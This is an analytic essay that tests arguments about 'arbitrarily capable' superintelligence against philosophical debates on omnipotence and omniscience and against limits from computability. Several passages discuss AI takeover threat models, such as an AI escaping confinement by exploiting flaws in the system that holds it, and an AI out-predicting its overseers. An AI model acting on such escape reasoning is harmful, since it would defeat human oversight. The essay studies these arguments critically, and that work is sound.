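# Do arguments about arbitrarily capable AI rest on a coherent idea of maximal power?

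## What arguments about superintelligence assume about capability

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all the tasks people care about. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether people could control it. In many of their arguments, they describe it as "arbitrarily capable", as "optimal", or as able to do whatever is possible. These phrases let an author avoid guessing how clever the machine would be or what methods it would find. They also raise the questions of whether anything could fit such a description and, if nothing could, which of the arguments still hold for an AI that is better than people by some finite margin.

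The blog Wait But Why (2015) claims that a superintelligence "would likely be able to solve every problem in humanity", including climate change, cancer, hunger, disputes in economics and ethics, and even ageing and death. It argues from a comparison with chimpanzees, which cannot build a skyscraper or even grasp that somebody built one. In the same way, we could not follow what a machine slightly more intelligent than us was doing, even if it tried to explain, and a superintelligence would be far more intelligent than that machine. The post concludes that anything people can do would be trivial for a superintelligence, and that it could presumably rearrange atoms with ease. By the same reasoning, it could also drive humanity extinct. But the comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because people are far more capable than chimpanzees and there is still a great deal they cannot do.

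### Definitions of superintelligence

The standard definitions are more modest than this. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the same passage, reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he reasons that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Good's definition compares the machine with clever people and does not imply that intelligence has a maximum or that anything could reach one, although he does allude to divinity in the paper's abstract, writing that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

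In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term by comparison with people, applying it to any mind that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that the reference to domains excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom allows that a machine might surpass people by doing human thinking faster, by combining many smaller minds, or by thinking in ways that people cannot in practice. The guide also acknowledges that nobody knows how intelligent a mind could possibly be. Bostrom's case for concern requires only that machines could be much more intelligent than people, whatever the upper limit is. In support of that claim, Bostrom cites faster components, larger memories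 and the ease of copying software.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most concrete standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI). At a minimum, the system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. The cut-off is needed because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, a large enough group could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than the group.

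Genewein and colleagues state that such a system would be neither omniscient (knowing every truth) nor omnipotent (all-powerful). It could not send signals faster than light, it would have to wait for experiments on living things and economies to finish, and it would work from imperfect measurements. Some problems would remain impractical to compute. The paper adds that knowing these limits does not settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1800. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want), makes the same point with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

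### Three readings of "arbitrarily capable"

The meaning of the sentence "An arbitrarily capable AI could break into any computer system" depends on which of three ideas "arbitrarily capable" stands for.

One is **maximal capability**, a level that no possible agent could exceed. The sentence then means that a maximally capable agent could break into every possible system. This is true only if such a maximum exists and no possible system is secure against an agent that has it. A single system without an exploitable flaw would make the sentence false, because even the most capable agent could not break into it.

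Another is **unbounded capability**, which means that capability can rise past any given level, without implying that a highest level exists. The sentence then means that for each computer system, some level of capability is enough to break into it. Different systems may require different levels. If those levels rise without end, no single AI could break into every system, just as no whole number is larger than all the others.

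The last is **threshold capability**, some finite level that is enough for a stated result. In this sense, the sentence means that an AI above that level could break into the systems that banks, hospitals and armies actually use, so a flawless system that nobody has installed would not count against it. This is the narrowest of the claims, but in one way the most demanding, because anyone who makes it has to explain where the level lies and why an AI could reach it. Neither follows from the unbounded claim. If the world contains finitely many computer systems, and each can be broken into at some level of capability, then the highest of those levels is enough for all of them, but it might be higher than engineers can build or physics allows.

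Writers switch between these readings without noticing. Wait But Why quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who holds that problems are hard only relative to a level of intelligence. A slight rise in intelligence turns some of them from impossible to obvious, and after a substantial rise "all of them will become obvious". But even if each problem becomes solvable at some level of intelligence, it does not follow that all of them are solvable at any single level. Bostrom, quoted in the same post, is more careful. He says it is hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help with, and his examples are disease, poverty and environmental destruction. That is a threshold claim about a short list of named problems, and critics could dispute it one problem at a time.

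The unbounded reading is useful for finding what AI cannot do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often tacitly assume that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. To examine this assumption, they define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the laws of physics, then look for tasks it would still do badly. The definition suits their purpose because anything an arbitrarily capable machine cannot do is also impossible for a weaker one. But a weaker machine may be unable to do things that an arbitrarily capable one could, so an argument for danger that begins with what an arbitrarily capable AI could do does not yet establish anything about the AI that some company will train next year.

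Limits on even the most capable AI do not show that there is little room above human ability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagined an AI equal to ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, all working together and equipped with robot bodies around the world. Such an AI would be very far ahead of humanity without being omniscient. Much smaller advantages can seem uncanny too. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, an ordinary human with an unusual skill, who correctly identified Indonesia as the place where a photograph of nothing but blue sky was taken.

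### When a limit is missing or misleading

An argument about superintelligence may assume that a series of ever more capable AIs ends in the most capable possible AI, and study that one agent in place of the whole series. The philosopher of science John Norton has shown how this kind of reasoning goes wrong in physics. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) distinguishes two things that scientists often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the thing under study. An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the thing under study.

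Norton's first illustration is a body that falls from rest through a thin medium. Its speed after time *t* is (*g*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures the drag. When *k* is small, the speed early in the fall is very nearly *gt*. The equation "*v* = *gt*" is an approximation when used as a rough description of this body. A second, imaginary body that falls in a vacuum and obeys *v* = *gt* exactly is an idealization. Moving from the approximation to the idealization is harmless here, but not for a colony of bacteria. The usual law of exponential growth is slightly wrong for any real colony, because bacteria come in whole numbers, and the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. But a colony of infinitely many bacteria does not obey the law perfectly, because the equation then reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

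Three shapes show what can happen in general. In each case the quantity to watch is the ratio of surface area to volume.

A capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length *a*, with a hemispherical cap at each end, has surface area 2π*a* + 4π and volume π*a* + 4π/3. As *a* grows, the caps matter less and the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 has the same ratio, so anyone who studies the infinite cylinder will learn something true about long capsules.

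A sphere of radius *r* has surface area 4π*r*² and volume 4π*r*³/3, so the ratio of surface to volume is 3/*r*, which tends to 0 as the sphere grows. But there is no infinite sphere whose ratio is 0, because a sphere is the set of points at the same distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another. The number 0 is still a good approximation for very large spheres, but no idealization corresponds to it.

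If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, its volume is 4π*a*/3, where *a* is half its length, and its surface area approaches π²*a*. The ratio of surface to volume therefore tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. If the stretching never stops, the shape seems to become an infinite cylinder of radius 1. That cylinder does exist, but its ratio is 2. The ratios differ because an ellipsoid of any length is thinner halfway to the tip than in the middle, while the cylinder has the same width throughout. Using the cylinder's ratio for a long ellipsoid would therefore give the wrong answer, and lengthening the ellipsoid would not remove the error.

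Such mismatches also occur in physics. Norton describes a row of weights joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. With any finite number of weights, the row conserves energy and its present state determines its future, but with infinitely many, it can start moving without a cause and gain energy without a source.

A series of ever more capable AIs might resemble any of the three shapes. There may be no most capable agent, just as there is no infinite sphere. Or a limiting agent may exist but differ from every agent in the series. The best-known candidate is AIXI, a mathematical definition of the most intelligent agent, which no computer could run. Unlike every real agent, an agent with unlimited computing time never has to decide what is worth thinking about.

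An argument is not refuted merely because it mentions an impossible machine. *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome* (Fletcher 2018) builds on Norton's distinction to argue that an approximation can be useful even when no consistent model of the infinite case exists. A surface-to-volume ratio of 0, for example, is approximately right for very large spheres. An incoherent "maximally capable AI" might likewise be shorthand for something true about very capable ones, and we can find out by restating the argument without it.

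### A test for arguments about risk

That restatement can take two steps, and the same steps apply to every argument for AI risk framed in terms of arbitrary, optimal or unlimited capability.

The first step in testing an argument is to replace maximal capability with unbounded capability. This means removing the agent at the top and checking whether the conclusion holds for every AI beyond some point in the series. The argument fails at this step if its conclusion depends on a property that only the limiting agent has, just as the cylinder has the ratio 2 and none of the ellipsoids do. The second step is to replace unbounded capability with threshold capability. This means naming a finite level and asking whether an AI at that level would be enough for the conclusion and whether there is reason to expect one. The argument *stands* if its conclusion survives both replacements intact. It *weakens*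 if the conclusion survives only in a milder form, such as a probability instead of a certainty, or only with a new premise about the world. Otherwise, it *fails*.

Suppose someone argues that a maximally capable AI could break into any computer system, and that people therefore could not keep it confined to one. If a flawless system is possible, the premise is false on both the maximal and unbounded readings, since no amount of skill can exploit a flaw that does not exist. This objection does not affect the threshold version, which requires only that the system in which people actually keep the AI has a flaw that AI can exploit. Whether it does is a question about software and budgets. The conclusion can still be reached from this new premise, so the original argument is weaker, but the danger it warns of may be no smaller. According to Arbital, most alignment problems should likewise appear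 well short of full superintelligence, so assuming a superintelligence is usually sufficient to produce the problem but rarely necessary.

### Thresholds that AI has already passed

As of late 2026, AI systems have reached some of the relevant levels of capability. Genewein and colleagues list what the strongest systems have done, usually at great expense. AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. It has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks.

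The achievement closest to the sentence about computer systems involves Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. An AI working on its own found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let somebody who already has limited access to a machine take fuller control of it. Finding such flaws is a much weaker ability than being able to break into any system from outside, but this finite level of skill matters to anyone who hopes to confine an AI by giving it limited access to a machine.

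These systems are not superintelligent by the DeepMind standard. Genewein and colleagues describe present models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match the median person across most cognitive tasks. The weak points they name are continual learning, robust planning, and tasks that require keeping track of a very large amount of material at once. They also conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford to reach a threshold that only the richest laboratories can reach now, even if the best systems never improved again.

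## Can there be an all-powerful being? The paradox of the stone

Long before anyone thought of AI, philosophers and theologians argued about whether there could be a highest level of power. They were arguing about God, whom Western religions have traditionally described as omnipotent, or all-powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the absolute sense, an omnipotent being can bring about anything at all, including a shapeless cube. In the comparative sense, an omnipotent being may be unable to do some things, but no possible being could have more power overall. The most famous objection to omnipotence is the question of whether an omnipotent being could make a stone so heavy that it could not lift it.

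### The argument

*The paradox of the stone*, a University of Notre Dame handout, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Either God can make a stone that God cannot lift, or God cannot make such a stone.
2. If God can make it, there is something God cannot do, which is to lift the stone.
3. If God cannot make it, there is something God cannot do, which is to make the stone.
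4. Either way, there is something God cannot do.
5. Therefore God is not omnipotent.

Step 2 has a gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* points out that a being that could make such a stone, but never does, can still lift every stone. A being that could lose its omnipotence can also avoid the paradox by making a stone, lifting it, and then giving up its power, after which it could not move the stone. The paradox is therefore a problem only for a being that is always omnipotent and could not have been otherwise. Theologians have traditionally believed in such a God, so the gap does not help them much.

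### Mavrodes, Frankfurt and Savage

In 1963, George Mavrodes replied that the task of making the stone contradicts itself. As *Two puzzles about omnipotence* explains, someone can normally make a thing too heavy for them to lift without contradiction. The contradiction appears when the maker is omnipotent, because an omnipotent being can lift any stone. Mavrodes called this a "pseudo-task" and held that failing to perform one shows no lack of power. Thomas Aquinas had already said in the thirteenth century that omnipotence does not extend to contradictions, and the view still has defenders. Hewitt (2025), in *On Omnipotence*, argues that we are misled by language, because we can put together the words for an impossible stone and then suppose that they describe something.

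C. Wade Savage objected in 1967 that this reply begs the question, because the stone is impossible only if its maker is omnipotent, and the dispute is about whether anything could be omnipotent. Bosse, who discusses the objection on a theology forum, still finds Mavrodes's position reasonable. The charge of circularity is not decisive. To show that omnipotence is contradictory, a critic has to suppose that an omnipotent being exists and derive a contradiction, and Mavrodes can start from the same supposition.

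A stronger objection, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "creating a stone its creator cannot lift" is a possible task. A builder does it by pouring a one-ton block of concrete. Mavrodes has shown that the task is contradictory under one description, but under this other description the builder can do something that an omnipotent being apparently cannot.

In 1964 Harry Frankfurt replied to the paradox without assuming that omnipotence excludes contradictory tasks. In *The Logic of Omnipotence* (Frankfurt 1998), which reprints the reply, he complains that Mavrodes supports this assumption only by noting that Aquinas accepted it too. Suppose instead that God can do the impossible. Then God can make a stone that God cannot lift, and can also lift it, since lifting it is no more impossible than making it. The blog post *Getting Stoned* (2020) turns this into a dilemma for the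 critic. If an omnipotent being can perform contradictory tasks, it can make the stone, and the resulting contradiction is no obstacle. If it cannot perform them, its failure to make the stone is no defect.

This defeats the argument as stated, but anyone who chooses the contradictory option must accept omnipotence in the absolute sense. René Descartes seems to have accepted it, writing that God could have made it false that twice four is eight. The usual objection is that if God could make 2 × 4 equal 9, then it is possible that God does so. Necessarily, if God does so, then 2 × 4 = 9. So 2 × 4 could equal 9, which is false. To avoid this conclusion, Descartes would have to reject a standard rule of the logic of possibility or deny that a power to do something implies that doing it is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earl Conee denied this implication in 1991.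 But it is hard to say what it means to have the power to do something that could not possibly happen.

Savage's own solution was to deny step 3, the claim that being unable to make the stone is a limit on power. Suppose a being can make and lift stones of any weight. It cannot make a stone that it cannot lift, but only because it can lift any stone. Now compare a child who can mould balls of clay weighing up to one kilogram and can lift ten kilograms. She cannot make a ball too heavy for her to lift either, but she also cannot make one heavier than a kilogram. Since the being has no such limit, the inability to make something too heavy to lift does not by itself show a limit on what one can make.

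This seems right, and it also applies to stones that are hard to lift for other reasons, such as being very slippery. But the builder can perform a task that the omnipotent being cannot. If that is not a weakness, then omnipotence cannot be the ability to perform every task that anyone can perform.

### The man who can only scratch his ear

The natural repair of limiting omnipotence to what is logically possible fails, whether that means anything possible for somebody or anything possible for the being in question.

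If being all-powerful means being able to do anything that somebody can do, trivial examples refute the definition. In *Maximal Power*, Flint and Freddoso (1983) describe Smith, who cannot say something that only Jones is saying at that moment. Jones can, but nobody would call Smith weak for being unable to. Similarly, most of us could come to know that we have never been omnipotent, but an omnipotent being could not.

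If an omnipotent being is one that can do everything possible for it, then McEar, a character philosophers took from Alvin Plantinga's 1967 work, is omnipotent. McEar can scratch his ear, and by nature he can do nothing else, so he can do everything possible for him.

Edward Wierenga argued that McEar could not exist, and it is hard to see how anyone could scratch an ear without also moving a finger. Richard La Croix proposed applying the definition only to beings that are otherwise like God, which excludes McEar but leaves omnipotence in general undefined. Erik Wielenberg suggested in 2000 that a being is omnipotent if lack of power is never even part of the reason it cannot bring something about. McEar fails this test because he plainly lacks power.

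Wielenberg's proposal has some intuitive support. Hill, in *Giving Up Omnipotence*, illustrates it with a Hercules who has promised not to lift any ten-pound stones and is by nature too honest to break his word. If Hercules leaves such a stone on the ground, we learn nothing about his strength. But Hill objects that strength and honesty are easy to tell apart, whereas "power" and "ability" ordinarily mean the same thing. Until someone explains how a being could have the power to do something yet be unable to do it, the definition relies on the idea it was supposed to clarify.

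### From tasks to states of affairs

Most recent accounts of omnipotence describe the results a being can bring about instead of the tasks it can perform. The task "making a stone one cannot lift" is incomplete until we know who "one" is. A state of affairs, which is a way things could be, has no such gap because it takes a whole sentence to express. "There is a stone that its maker cannot lift" expresses a possible state of affairs, and an omnipotent being could bring it about by getting a builder to make a concrete block too heavy for the builder to lift. "There is a stone that a being cannot lift while it is omnipotent" expresses an impossible one, which nobody could bring about. On these accounts, then, the builder can't bring about any result here that the omnipotent being can't.

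Leibniz held a simple theory of this kind, on which an omnipotent being can bring about any possible world, meaning any complete way things could be. The theory surprisingly implies that every possible world contains an omnipotent being, since no being could bring about a world in which it never existed. It also implies that the being would have to settle every detail of the world it chose, including what everyone in it decides to do.

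It doesn't help either to require only that the being can bring about every state of affairs that might or might not have been so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several that an omnipotent being could not bring about. It cannot now bring it about that a raindrop fell yesterday, and once Parmenides has given a lecture, it cannot make him lecture for the first time. It could never bring it about that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent being ever exists, although an ordinary being might do this by making a snowflake in a world without an omnipotent being.

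Flint and Freddoso try to allow for all of this with five conditions for an account of maximal power. Under these conditions, the account should be stated in terms of states of affairs, including results that a being gets by influencing other people, as a mother does when she offers her child a choice between Rice Krispies and a cereal he hates. It should require such a being to bring about only what somebody could possibly bring about. It should also leave room for the view that the past is fixed, so that no one can now undo a basketball game that Jones played two days ago.

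Their next condition concerns free choice. Flint and Freddoso hold that nothing can cause a free decision in advance. Suppose Jones is free to write to his wife, but in his present circumstances he would freely decide not to. An omnipotent being could put Jones in those circumstances, but could not then get him to write the letter freely. If instead Jones would write, the being could not get him to refrain freely. Either way, there is a possible outcome that only Jones could produce, and Flint and Freddoso do not count this against the being's omnipotence. Their last condition, which is deliberately vague, is that an omnipotent being must have the kind of power that such a being clearly ought to have. This is enough to rule out McEar.

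Under the resulting definition, a being is omnipotent at a given moment if it can bring about everything that anyone at all could bring about from that point. The definition holds fixed the whole past and the facts about what other agents would freely choose, which the being does not control. McEar is not omnipotent, because other people can do far more than scratch their ears. A being that cannot change yesterday's weather can still be omnipotent, since nobody else can change it either.

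The definition requires facts about what people would freely do in situations that may never arise. Some philosophers deny that such facts exist. They argue that if nothing about the offer of a grant causes or guarantees that Jessica would accept it, it cannot be true in advance that she would.

### Omnipotence as a perfect will

In *Understanding omnipotence*, Pearce and Pruss (2012) define omnipotence as perfect freedom of will and perfect efficacy of will, rather than by listing states of affairs. Human power, they say, is limited because we are not entirely free in what we will and often fail to carry out what we have willed. An omnipotent being would have neither limit. McEar presents no obvious difficulty for this account, because if he can will only to scratch his ear, his will is not perfectly free, and if he can will to move a mountain, it is not perfectly effective.

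Efficacy is hard to define. Pearce and Pruss require that if the being willed any proposition, even an impossible one, it would intentionally bring that proposition about. Hill replies that this seems false in the impossible case where God wills that every necessary truth be false. Hill argues that in the closest situation to ours where God wills this, God fails, because success would make infinitely many necessary truths false and failure only a few.

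Pearce (2017), in *Counterpossible Dependence and the Efficacy of the Divine Will*, answers by comparing God's will with a golfer's. A golfer who wants to sink a putt relies on a club, a ball and the wind, any of which can go wrong. Pearce proposes that when God wills something, the result is nothing over and above the willing, much as a statue is nothing over and above its clay, so nothing can go wrong between them. Pearce accepts that there might be true contradictions if God were irrational, but on this view there are none, because God is rational by nature.

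### Should believers give up the word?

Peter Geach thought that Christians did not need to believe that God is omnipotent. In 1973 he argued that there are many things God cannot do, such as break a promise, so people who call God omnipotent are mistaken. He thought believers needed God to be almighty instead, meaning that God has power *over* all things, is the source of all power, and cannot be thwarted. None of this implies the power *to do* all things. Flint and Freddoso agree that these are different properties, though they think God could have both. Peter van Inwagen complained that almightiness "tells us nothing about what God is able to do". For example, a being that could create only pebbles might be almighty, provided that nothing else existed without its permission.

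Hill also wants to drop omnipotence, but for a different reason. He imagines a God who by nature cannot directly move red objects, though he can send a wind to blow them along. "God directly moves a red ball" then describes something impossible, so a definition that requires only the power to produce possible results does not count this inability against God's omnipotence. Hill adds further limits until he arrives at TIB, a being trapped forever in a box, who can only send telepathic orders to devoted servants. Together the servants can produce any possible result that does not involve TIB himself acting outside the box. Hill concludes that definitions like Flint and Freddoso's would count TIB as omnipotent when he obviously is not.

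The example is convincing only if it matters how a being gets its results. Someone who judges power by what a being can get done might call TIB omnipotent, and Flint and Freddoso do count influence over others as a large part of power. Hill's positive proposal is also less drastic than it sounds. He thinks believers can give up the word "omnipotent" without thinking that God can do any less than they thought before. They can still hold that God is the most powerful possible being, which is what omnipotence means in the comparative sense.

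### Comparing powers

The comparative sense needs some way to tell which of two beings has more power overall. This is easy if the first being can do everything the second can, and more. But suppose only the first can boil the sea and only the second can light a lamp. Then neither being's list of powers contains the other's. In mathematical terms, such lists are only *partially ordered*, which means that some pairs are neither equal nor ranked one above the other.

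We would probably say that boiling the sea takes more power, but then we are judging how much each ability matters as well as checking which abilities are on the lists. Counting abilities will not settle such cases, because a being that could move a feather into any of infinitely many positions, but could not shift a boulder, would have infinitely many powers and not be omnipotent.

If some pairs of beings cannot be ranked by power, "no possible being has more power" is a weaker claim than "this being has more power than every other". Several beings might each be unsurpassed, or none might be. Morriston (2001) points out in *Omnipotence and the Anselmian God* that for any degree of power there may be a greater one. Even if a being could release an infinite amount of energy, measuring power by that amount would not guarantee a maximum, because standard set theory has no largest infinite number.

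Morriston also worries that the most power anyone could have might not be very much. He imagines Sally, who exists in every possible world and dislikes levitating rocks so much that she always prevents them. No possible being could then make a ten-ton rock hover a mile above the ground. Sally might be as powerful as any possible being, but it would be odd to call her all-powerful when we can easily imagine someone who can do everything she can and also levitate rocks. A believer could reply that what we can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible. Even so, Morriston has shown that a being could meet the comparative definition without being able to do everything people normally expect of an omnipotent being.

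### Two omnipotent beings

Suppose that one omnipotent being tries to move a feather while another tries to keep it still. It seems neither could prevail, so one would be unable to move a feather and the other unable to keep it still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there could not be two omnipotent beings. It adds that a being with the ability to act but not the opportunity would not be omnipotent, because power includes both, and nothing could prevent an omnipotent being from using its powers.

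Richard Swinburne believes that several omnipotent beings could exist together. One defense is that they would know everything and be perfectly good, and so would never disagree. But they could still want different things when a choice is morally indifferent, as the choice of whether to move a feather may be.

Mele and Smith (1988), in *The New Paradox of the Stone*, accept the conflict but deny that it leads to a contradiction. In their story, Fred, an omnipotent being, creates an omnipotent companion, Barney, and then tries to lift a stone that Barney is trying to hold down. Moving a stone that an omnipotent being wills to keep still is impossible, so Fred's failure does not show that he lacks omnipotence. The same reasoning applies to Barney if he fails to hold down a stone that Fred wills to move. The stone will still either move or stay where it is, and Mele and Smith suggest that it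 could do either, provided that nothing *causes* it to. Each being can stop the other from deciding the outcome, but neither can decide it himself.

The solution is consistent if uncaused events are possible, but it has a drawback, as Mele and Smith recognize. If Fred and Barney opposed each other in everything, each might rarely get his way and achieve less than an ordinary person does, yet still count as omnipotent. Sarah Adams has raised a related difficulty, which Pearce discusses. If omnipotence means that nobody can resist a being's will, then whether a being is omnipotent seems to depend partly on who else exists, not just on what the being is like. Pearce again answers that nothing could come between God's will and its result.

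On the purely comparative definition, a stalemate over a feather does not refute either being's omnipotence, because it does not show that any being could have more power overall. The contradiction appears only if nothing could ever thwart an omnipotent being, a further requirement that is close to the absolute sense. The stone paradox is likewise a serious problem for a being that is supposed to be able to do anything whatsoever, unless one follows Descartes and gives up ordinary logic. But a being with unsurpassed power may be unable to make the stone, change the past or decide for Jones whether he freely writes to his wife, and still be omnipotent in the comparative sense. To show otherwise, a critic would have to describe a possible being with more power overall.

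## Can anything know every truth? Limits from logic and computation

In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that nothing could be omniscient, because there is no set of all truths. Knowledge would otherwise seem to have a clearer maximum than power, since two beings may each be able to do something the other cannot, but nobody could know more than a being that knew every truth. Grim's argument uses a technique from nineteenth-century mathematics that can also be used to show limits on what anyone can predict and what any computer can decide.

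### Grim's argument

Plantinga and Grim (1993), in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, published the letters in which they disputed the argument. It has six steps:

1. Suppose there is a set *T* that contains every truth.
2. *T* has subsets, which are all the possible selections of its members, including the selection of none of them and the selection of all of them.
3. Each subset has a truth of its own. Take any truth, such as that snow is white. Either it belongs to the subset or it does not, and whichever is the case is a truth about that particular subset.
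4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of *T*.
5. But any set has more subsets than members.
6. So there are more truths than *T* has members, and *T* leaves some out.

Step 5 is Cantor's theorem. It is easy to check for small sets, since a set of three things has eight subsets, but infinite sets need a proof. Suppose somebody claims to have paired the members of *T* with its subsets so that every subset has a partner. Let *D* be the set of all members that do not belong to their partner subset, and let *d* be the partner of *D*. If *d* belongs to *D*, then it belongs to its partner subset, so by the definition of *D* it does not belong to *D*. If *d* does not belong to *D*, then it meets the condition for membership, so it does belong to *D*. Both cases are contradictory, so *D* has no partner, contrary to the claim. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

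Alvin Plantinga replied that omniscience does not require a set of truths. "Every proposition is either true or not true" is a claim about all propositions, and we can understand it without gathering them into a set. Similarly, God could know every true proposition even if no set contained them all.

One of Grim's two answers was that standard logic explains "every" using a set of the things the word covers, so "within any logic we have" there is no way to speak of every proposition. Plantinga thought that we must already understand "every" to follow this explanation, under which a claim about everything is true if *every* member of the set fits it.

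Grim also answered by rebuilding the argument without sets. Suppose that some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and try to pair each truth with a property that truths can have. The property of being a truth that lacks its own partner property has no partner, for the same reason as before. So there are more such properties than there are truths with the original property. Since there is a separate truth about each of these properties, the original property can't belong to all truths.

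Plantinga responded by denying that the troublesome property exists. When plausible claims together lead to a contradiction, he gives up the least obvious one, and he found it far more obvious that every proposition is true or not true than that this property exists. Grim objected that if it is not a property, it is at least a condition, and one can restate the argument using conditions instead. He added that mathematicians who refused to use diagonal arguments would lose some of their most important theorems.

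Plantinga's last objection was that Grim's position undermines itself. The claim "no proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. The argument's premises are too, so if they implied that there are no such propositions, they would imply that they don't exist. Grim's preferred reply was that he was asserting nothing and was only showing Plantinga where Plantinga's own beliefs led. Lembke (2012) thinks Plantinga won. Catterson (2023) also rejects the argument in *Truth without truths*, arguing that "truth" is not a proper *sortal* (a term, like "cat", for things we can tell apart and count).

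Plantinga and Grim both accepted that their dispute rested on conflicting intuitions, and that it concerned any claim about absolutely everything, not just claims about God. Plantinga also suggested that an omniscient being is one with the greatest possible degree of knowledge, which resembles the comparative sense of omnipotence. Anyone whom Grim convinced, he said, could look for another way to describe that degree. But if every set of truths leaves some truth out, knowledge may increase without limit and have no greatest degree.

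### Predicting a machine that does the opposite

An AI could not store every truth, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many, and showing this does not require Cantor's theorem. But a machine can often work out an answer it has not stored, as a pocket calculator does with sums, so it matters more whether a machine could correctly answer any question it was asked. It could not, as an example involving a lamp shows.

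Suppose that at five to twelve a predictor must announce whether a lamp will be on at noon, and that the lamp's switch detects the announcement and puts the lamp in the opposite state. Even if the predictor understands the switch perfectly and knows what would follow from each announcement, whichever one it makes will be false. This problem is different from chaos, in which small measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast.

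The predictor could avoid this problem by hiding its forecast from the switch. But it cannot hide a forecast from itself, so a machine that always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do cannot predict its own behaviour, however intelligent it is.

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert generalized this result to any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe, whether by prediction, observation or memory. Someone first sets up the device to address a particular question. Wolpert says the device can *infer* a feature of the universe if, for each value the feature might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the feature has that value. No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" A faster computer or different laws of physics would not remove this limit, since the definition mentions neither computing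 power nor physical laws.

Two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusions either. Suppose someone asks the first device whether the second will answer yes, while asking the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so at least one is wrong. The proof assumes only that people can set up each device however they like, regardless of how they set up the other.

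One device could still infer the other's conclusions, as long as the other could not do the same in return. A single device could even infer the conclusions of all the others, but there could not be two such devices, just as it seemed there could not be two omnipotent beings who could never be thwarted. If an AI and its overseers each used an inference device, at most one side could be guaranteed to predict the other's device correctly. But Wolpert's theorem concerns guarantees that cover every question. A device that went wrong only when someone deliberately set it against another device would still be right about almost anything people wanted to know.

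### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing used a diagonal argument to show that no general method can settle certain questions about computer programs. Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose a program, *H*, could always determine correctly whether any given program would finish on any given input. Then somebody could use *H* to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes a program's text and uses *H* to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if *H*'s answer is yes and stopping if it is no.

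When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if *H* reports that it will finish, and finishes if *H* reports that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no program can always tell correctly whether a program will finish. Mathematicians call a question *undecidable* if no single method answers it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) mentions alongside the halting problem, extends the result to every question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. A related obstacle prevents any computer from running the ideal agent AIXI.

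Turing's theorem does not imply that there is some particular program that nobody can check. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check. It is harder to check a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether this program would stop until November 2026, when Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis, found with its AI. The proof implies that the program would run forever. Turing's theorem was never an obstacle to finding this out. For any single program, either always answering "it finishes" or always answering "it runs forever" is a correct method, and the difficulty is knowing which.

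There is also a limit on what we can prove about a single program, but it depends on which axioms we accept. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never stop, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, nobody could prove this from those axioms alone. Someone could prove it only by accepting further axioms.

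### Can anyone check whether a program is harmful?

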